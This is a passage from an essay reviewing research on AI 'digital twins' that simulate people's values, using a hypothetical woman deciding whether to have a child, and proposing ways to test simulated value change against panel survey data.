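It is unclear why these twins did so much better than those in the larger test. Newer models are probably only part of the answer, since Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and never got a correlation above 0.232. Differences in the questions may matter more. Park and colleagues removed duplicate questions, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. When the twins in the revised study played games about sharing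 money, the extra data did not help them, and none of the prompted twins predicted a person's choices better than the group average did. If twins do well mainly on subjects the person has already talked about, they may work less well for Ana, who can't describe her life as a mother.

In *ValueSim*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to predict people's values specifically. They took 100 people from the World Values Survey, turned up to 232 of each person's answers into a life story, and had a language model predict the remaining answers. They used three prompts to have the model predict how the person would think, feel and act, and a fourth to combine the results. The best version was right 50.4% of the time, compared with 19.4% for guessing and 43.7% for the same model without the story or the extra prompts. Accuracy improved more slowly after about 100 answers per person. The method would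 probably do better with current models, which are much stronger. But it was designed to predict a person's answers from others in the same survey, not what they would say years later.

A different approach is to train a model on what people do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than specialized psychological models in all but one of the experiments they compared. In these tests, Centaur was given each participant's earlier choices in the same experiment. Fifty rounds of choosing between slot machines reveal a lot about a person, but Ana can't repeatedly try out having a child to provide similar evidence. When Peng and colleagues built their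 twins on Centaur, the twins performed worse than those built on GPT-4.1.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a larger collection of experiments, with 208,021 participants. Giving the models each participant's age, gender, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers, where available, hardly changed how well they predicted that participant's behavior. These descriptions are less detailed than a two-hour interview, and many of the tasks, such as judging whether "seaplane" is a word, have little to do with values.

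The same study found that training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant makes it slightly worse at predicting people. In the Qwen family of models, this loss grew from 0.02 standard deviations to 0.16 over four generations. One likely reason is that companies train assistants to give correct answers, but people often give wrong ones.

### How twins differ from the people they imitate

Digital twins are too similar to one another. In the mega-study by Peng and colleagues, their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, simulations based on demographics showed 70% of the participants' variation, and adding interviews and surveys raised this to 87%.

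The models also rely on stereotypes. In the mega-study, the fully informed twins' answers differed from those of twins given only demographics by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, but from the real people's answers by 0.25. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. If the same were true of Ana's AI, people with more unusual lives would get worse advice.

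Twins also tend to give socially approved answers. They were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. Their answers are also more sensible than people's. Toubia and colleagues asked whether respondents would take a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing them to prevent a flu with a 10% chance of killing them. About 45% of the people refused, but only 4% of the twins did. A twin that answers this way might never report regretting having a child, or wanting the promotion more than another evening at home.

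Exaggeration is the distortion that matters most for a simulated experience. Park and colleagues ran five experiments on both people and twins, testing how changes in a situation affected responses. Even the twins with the most data overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. This is partly because of how psychologists measure effects, which makes the same shift look larger in a group whose members hardly differ. But an AI that took such results literally could greatly overestimate how much motherhood would change Ana.

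### When people see an AI's portrait of their values

A twin might also disagree with a person because the person is wrong. *AI and My Values* (2026) reports a study in which people chatted casually for a month with Day, a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4. They also filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values, and the AI estimated their answers from the chats. According to the summary in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), the correlation between the AI's estimates and people's own answers was about 0.58, and 64% of the estimates were within one point.

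When the participants saw both portraits, five of the 20 preferred the AI's. One realized she had misread some of the questions. Another said Korean habits of answering surveys had led her to choose middle answers. A third thought the AI might have picked up "what I really believe versus what I want". For these people, the questionnaire may have been less accurate than the AI, so a study that scored the AI against it could have counted some correct estimates as errors.

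But others found the AI's explanations so persuasive that they changed their view of themselves on the spot, and several noticed themselves doing it. A person's agreement with a portrait is therefore weak evidence that it was accurate before they saw it. A persuasive mistake could mislead Ana even more easily, because the participants could check the AI's account against a lifetime of knowing themselves, while she has no memories of motherhood to check a prediction against.

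### Who Ana is now and who she would become

All of these twins imitate people as they were when researchers collected the data. They can score well on normalized accuracy this way, because it compares each twin with the same person only two weeks later. If motherhood changed Ana's answers to 15 out of 100 questions, a perfect twin of her present self would still match her answers to the other 85 but miss every change she had asked about.

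None of the systems described so far has been shown to predict how a particular person's values change after an experience. LifeMem, by Wang and colleagues, learns about events only after they happen. The invented people in *Do AI Personas Grow?*, by Wang and colleagues, changed in the expected direction about as often as they would have by chance.

Chatbots that play a user's older self appear to go further, since they talk about a life the user has not lived. *Future You* (2024) describes an early one, which reduced users' anxiety and made them feel more connected to their future selves. These benefits do not depend on the older self being accurate, nor do those of the animated older selves that Poonsiriwong and colleagues built.

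In 2024, the ethicist Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a patient preference predictor that would use a language model to predict which treatment a patient would choose if they could no longer decide for themselves, based on things the patient had written or said. Doctors otherwise often have to ask relatives, who may not know. One objection is that the patient cannot correct a mistake. Another is that serious illness may change what someone values, so a model based on the healthy person could predict that they would refuse treatment even if they would now find life worth living. A defender can answer that the predictor is meant to respect what the patient wanted while they were able to decide. That is a good answer for many medical decisions, but it doesn't help Ana, who is asking about the values she would have afterward.

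Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines an AI adviser with two models of its user, one of who she is and one of who she wants to be. The second model has to change as her hopes do, and it may be incomplete or romanticized. Lang suggests the adviser should discuss large changes with her before accepting them, in case she is giving up on an ideal because it has become hard. Such an adviser could help Ana think about the kind of mother she hopes to be, but it could account for a change in her values only after the change had happened.

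A model might predict some changes by reasoning about how Ana's values depend on one another. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people value many things because of what they lead to, so an AI can work out values that a person has never expressed. In simplified form:

*value of an outcome* = *its value for its own sake* + *the value of the difference it makes to other things*

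Suppose Ana values financial security at 100 points and free evenings at 30, and does not care about the promotion for its own sake. The promotion would raise her chance of security by 20 percentage points and lower her chance of free evenings by 30. The promotion is therefore worth 20 − 9, or 11 points, so she wants it. If having a child made free evenings worth 100 points to her, the promotion would be worth 20 − 30, or −10 points, and she would turn it down.

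This is a good way to work out the consequences of a change, and it can explain why a mother might give up a job she still likes. But the AI can do the calculation only if it knows that evenings will be worth 100 points to Ana, and her present values don't include that number.

### Why the answer may be the typical mother's

Peng and colleagues compare a language model's usual answer to a starting estimate, which personal data then adjusts. A simple version is:

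*twin's answer* = *typical answer* + *k* × (*answer Ana's data suggest* − *typical answer*)

Here *k* is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the model relies on Ana's data. If a typical mother rates her desire for a promotion at 40 out of 100, Ana's data suggest 80, and *k* is 0.25, the twin answers 50. A small *k* is often reasonable, because weak evidence about one person should not outweigh strong evidence about millions. But if *k* is small for everyone, all the twins give nearly the same answer.

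Training a model to make fewer errors can make it worse at distinguishing between people. In the games about sharing money, the fine-tuned models in the revised study by Park and colleagues had a lower average error than any of the prompted twins, but did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Similarly, a model that always predicts that a mother would make the same choice again may usually be right, but it will never identify a mother who would regret her choice.

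The typical story may not be accurate even for most mothers. Language models learn about parenthood largely from what people write, and a mother who is bored or regretful may be less likely to publish her feelings than one who is happy. Those who do write about regret may have unusually dramatic stories. A tendency to give socially approved answers would make the twin sound even more like a mother who is exhausted but would not change a thing.

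Longer interviews with Ana would probably help only a little. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. An interview about her present life also cannot show how motherhood would change it. For that, the AI would need data on many people from before and after they had a child, to learn which earlier differences between them lead to different values later. It might find that women who had helped to raise younger siblings changed less than others. Even then, as de Font-Reaulx points out, some of what people value depends on circumstances so personal that nobody else's life is a reliable guide to it.

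## How could simulated values be checked against later ones?

Researchers could also test a simulation against records of how people changed after an experience, by comparing its predictions with what the same people valued years later.

### Sealing the predictions

Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people who might have a child in the next few years. They ask each person about their values twice, two weeks apart, and ask how the person expects to change. An AI builds a model of each person and simulates eight years with a child and eight years without one. The researchers keep the predictions sealed until they have questioned everyone again.

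Sealing the predictions keeps participants from hearing them and acting to match them, and keeps researchers from adjusting the model once they know the answers. The researchers should also fix the scoring rule in advance, so that they can't choose whichever comparison looks best. If a useless simulation had a 5% chance of looking good on each of 20 independent comparisons, it would look good on at least one of them 64% of the time.

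The two early interviews show how much people's answers vary when nothing has happened. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), real people's answers crossed the scale's midpoint on 8.1% of questions over ten days. On one language model, the answers of people simulated with existing methods crossed it on 14.9% to 18.1% of questions. A researcher who questioned these simulated people before and after a simulated birth would find changes that the birth had not caused. The paper's own method reduced the rate to 7.4%, so this problem looks fixable.

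### Using lives already on record

This test would take most of a decade, and by then the AI would be out of date. Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, allow a faster version. The German Socio-Economic Panel has run for 41 years and interviewed more than 28,000 people in 2023, according to *Synthetic Personalities*. Researchers could give an AI a woman's answers from 2012, tell it that she had a child in 2014, and compare its predictions for 2020 with her actual answers that year.

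Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, gave language models information from before 2023 about 500 members of a Dutch panel and had the models predict those people's answers from 2023. With no personal information, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers. The best combination of model and personal information matched 53.6%. But the models did not see how people had answered the same questions in earlier years, so the study tested how well they could infer someone's answers from other information about that person, not how well they could predict change.

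Old data also creates a risk of leakage, where the model's training data contains information about the answers. A model released in 2026 may have been trained on articles about how the panel's members changed, and its training data covers the recessions and elections they lived through. It could then reproduce the average change from that data and appear to have simulated it. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) describes a way to look for leakage. The researchers had digital twins predict the answers of 1,177 people surveyed repeatedly in 2020 and 2021. In some conditions they gave the twins a false date or told them about a fictional pandemic. If a false date changes the predictions, the model is relying on information about the period from its training data.

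Researchers could avoid most leakage by using a model trained only on text from before the later survey. They could also lock in their predictions before a panel's next survey round, which might be only a year away.

### Forecasts that need no simulation

A simulation is worth running only if it beats simpler forecasts. The simplest forecast is that a person's values will not change. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* cites a study of Australian adults questioned twice, two years apart. The correlation between their earlier and later answers was 0.58 for self-direction (valuing independent thought and action), but only 0.26 for power. Some of this instability probably comes from random variation in how people answer.

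These correlations show how well simple forecasts would do, as measured by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Suppose the average and variance of the answers stay the same and the correlation is *r*. Predicting no change then gives an error of 2(1 − *r*) times the variance. Predicting the group's average for everyone gives an error equal to the variance. Moving each person's old score toward the average, so that a fraction *r* of its original distance remains, gives an error of 1 − *r*² times the variance.

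| Forecast | Error for self-direction | Error for power |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's old score | 0.84 | 1.48 |
| The group's average for everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Old score moved toward the average | 0.66 | 0.93 |

For power, predicting no change is worse than ignoring what people said the first time. A simulation could easily beat the no-change prediction even if it captured little about each person, so researchers should also compare the simulation with the adjusted forecast in the last row.

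A better forecast adds the average change among people who had the experience. Lönnqvist and colleagues found in 2018 that new mothers' priorities shifted toward conservation values, which include security, conformity and tradition. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* lists studies in which values changed after migration, war, serious illness and a military mission in Afghanistan. In an Australian panel described by the Life Course Centre, after their first child was born, both men and women became more likely to see mothering as a woman's most important role. In British data, only women's attitudes became more traditional, and only some time after the birth. The average from one country may therefore be wrong for another.

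The average also depends on when researchers measure it. Zoch and Kapelle (2025) found that parents' concern about the environment fell in the first years after a birth, but that this effect later faded and turned slightly positive. According to a press release from idw, a German science news service, concern returned to its earlier level only when the children reached school age.

Other changes are hard to detect. *Personality trait development during the transition to parenthood* found no evidence that agreeableness, conscientiousness or emotional stability increased more in new parents than in people without children. PsyPost's *Mothers are less likely to endorse status-related life goals* describes a study in which major life goals stayed fairly stable through parenthood. When the average change is small, a simulation can improve on a prediction of "no change" only by predicting who will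 differ from the average.

### How well do people forecast themselves?

The third forecast the simulation has to beat is Ana's own. She knows things about herself that no survey records, but if Paul is right about transformative experience, she cannot foresee some of what matters most.

Psychologists have studied forecasts of feelings more than forecasts of values. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who call this affective forecasting, found that people usually know whether an event will feel good or bad but overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. In one study, young academics expected to be much less happy for years if they failed to get tenure, a permanent post. Academics who had been denied it were about as happy as those who had received it.

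With values, people seem to make the opposite mistake and expect too little change. In *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013), 2,717 adults rated how important ten basic values were to them. They then rated the values again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years. The researchers compared, for example, the changes that 30-year-olds predicted with the changes that 40-year-olds remembered. At every age they could analyze, people predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older reported over the previous one.

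Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on memory, so the older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed. A better study would ask people to predict their values and then question the same people again later.

Quoidbach and colleagues compared their personality results with tests that 3,808 other adults had taken twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the figure for those adults was 0.52. People in the study remembered changing by about that much (0.51) but predicted less change (0.65). Faulty memory is therefore a less likely explanation for the gap between remembered and predicted change, although the two groups took different personality tests. Random variation between tests also makes people look less stable than they are, so the true figure may be above 0.52 and closer to the predicted one. The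 researchers had no such comparison for values.

Even if the illusion is real, the study cannot show how accurate any one person's forecast is. Someone might underestimate how much she will change and still know which of her values will change most. *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* notes that very little research has examined whether people see their own values as changing. Some panels already record relevant expectations. Tran, Ivanova and colleagues (2024), in *Transition to Parenthood*, used a German panel to study whether the costs and rewards people expect from having children are related to their later satisfaction with family life. Researchers could use a similar design to score people's forecasts of their own values, though satisfaction is not the same as values.

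### What a 20% improvement would mean

Suppose the researchers get these results for the people who had a child:

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Reduction compared with "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.50 | – |
| Average change | 0.42 | 16% |
| Simulation | 0.40 | 20% |

The simulation cuts error by less than 5% (0.02/0.42) compared with predicting the average change for every parent, though a company selling it could truthfully advertise a 20% reduction. Four-fifths of that 20% reduction comes from knowing how parents change in general, which requires no model of any individual.

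The remaining gain might still matter. If 0.30 of each error is random variation in people's later answers, no forecast could remove it. That leaves a removable error of 0.12 for the average change and 0.10 for the simulation, which is about 17% lower.

The gain might also be luck. Suppose the difference between the two forecasts' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.3 across parents. With 200 parents, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.021, so a gain of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 parents, the standard error would be about 0.009, and the same gain would be a little over twice that.

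Researchers should also look separately at people who changed in the opposite direction from most parents, because for them the average-change forecast is worse than predicting no change. A simulation that correctly identified some of them could be very useful to Ana, even if it did no better than the average-change forecast for everyone else.

### The closest studies so far

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a language model to predict how people's values would change after an experience and then checked all the predictions against the results. Several studies cover parts of the problem.

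*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on records of about 65,000 people in the German panel to predict events in real people's lives. Given someone's history up to a random point, the model correctly predicted the next event, such as a marriage or a job change, 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for XGBoost, a standard statistical method. Its advantage was much larger when predicting both the event and the person's age at the time (35.3% versus 15.0%). Ana's AI could use such a model to simulate what happens to her, but would need another way to predict how those events change her values.

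*Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) followed 300 invented employees through six simulated workdays. On average, the language models got the direction of known psychological relationships right 84.3% of the time, such as more neurotic people being less engaged at work. But the models did not reproduce how one person's states vary together from day to day, which is closer to what Ana's AI has to predict.

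*Do AI Personas Grow?*, the study of invented people by Wang and colleagues, also measured the size of personality changes after life events. Only 11% to 16% of the changes were in the right direction and within the range the researchers took from human studies. That range describes average changes, so the low share is not clearly a failure. If individuals vary as much as the paper assumes, only about 5% to 8% of real people would fall within the range. A clearer failure is that every model tended to make people more conscientious after retirement, whereas real people become less so.

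Other studies, such as Wang and colleagues' LifeMem and *Beyond Static Snapshots*, test predictions of change only for groups. For whole countries, *ChronoCulture* (2026) found that six models often described current attitudes well but understated the differences between years. When attitudes changed strongly, the models predicted the direction of the change better than its size. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared models with surveys from about 1999 to 2023 and found them accurate across places but unreliable over time. A model's accuracy about what people value at one time is therefore weak evidence that it can predict how they will change.

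### What the test cannot reach

Researchers can check a simulation only against the life a participant actually lives. If a woman has a child, they can check her simulated life as a mother but not her simulated life without children, and Ana wants to compare the two. *Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation* makes such comparisons by running copies of the same invented person under different conditions, but it could validate the results only against patterns already known from real people. Researchers could check average differences by comparing women whose fertility treatment succeeded with similar women whose treatment failed, but failed treatment is painful and may also change people's values.

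People who choose an experience also differ from those who do not. Mothers care less about status than women without children, but if life goals barely change around a birth, much of that difference may have existed before they had children. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* also describes a study of English police, which suggested that trainees who already held certain values were more likely to develop them further. A simulation that is accurate for people who were eager to have children may be wrong about Ana, who is undecided. The researchers should therefore report results separately for participants who were undecided at the start.

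Ana's AI would also tell her its prediction, whereas the test keeps predictions secret. Hearing that she will lose interest in the promotion may lead her to stop working toward it, and she may lose interest as a result. Researchers could measure this effect by telling a random half of the participants what the AI predicted. Suppose that, among participants predicted to lose interest in promotion, 40% of those who weren't told did so, compared with 55% of those who were. Hearing the prediction would then have raised the share who lost interest by about 15 percentage points.

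Accurate predictions of how parenthood changes people's values would also be little evidence that simulations work for experiences nobody has had, such as living for 300 years. Language models are trained on text by millions of parents, and researchers can measure how parents change on average. Neither kind of evidence exists for a 300-year life. Researchers could partly test predictions about unfamiliar experiences by training a model only on text from before 2020 and having it predict how panel members' values changed during the pandemic lockdowns. But the training text would still include accounts of earlier epidemics and of people who spent months alone.

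### Are later values the right standard?

The test counts whatever people value later as the correct answer. This is reasonable for testing whether an AI can predict people's values, but it is a poor rule for deciding what the AI should help them achieve.

Suppose Ana's employer passes her over for promotion twice after she has a child, and at 40 she says she never cared much about being promoted. A simulation that predicted this answer would get a perfect score for accuracy. But she may have stopped wanting the promotion only because she could not get it. A simulation with a fairer employer would score worse but might be better evidence of what Ana's AI should help her pursue. Her approval of her life at 40 would not show which simulation is the better guide, since she might approve equally of a very different life.

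Coherent extrapolated volition is also hard to check because no survey can record extrapolated values that nobody has yet. On a smaller scale, researchers could have an AI predict how participants' priorities would change after a week of careful discussion, or after someone corrected a false belief, then carry out the discussion or correction and check the prediction. An AI that predicted these changes well might still be wrong about what the same people would want after fifty years of growing up.
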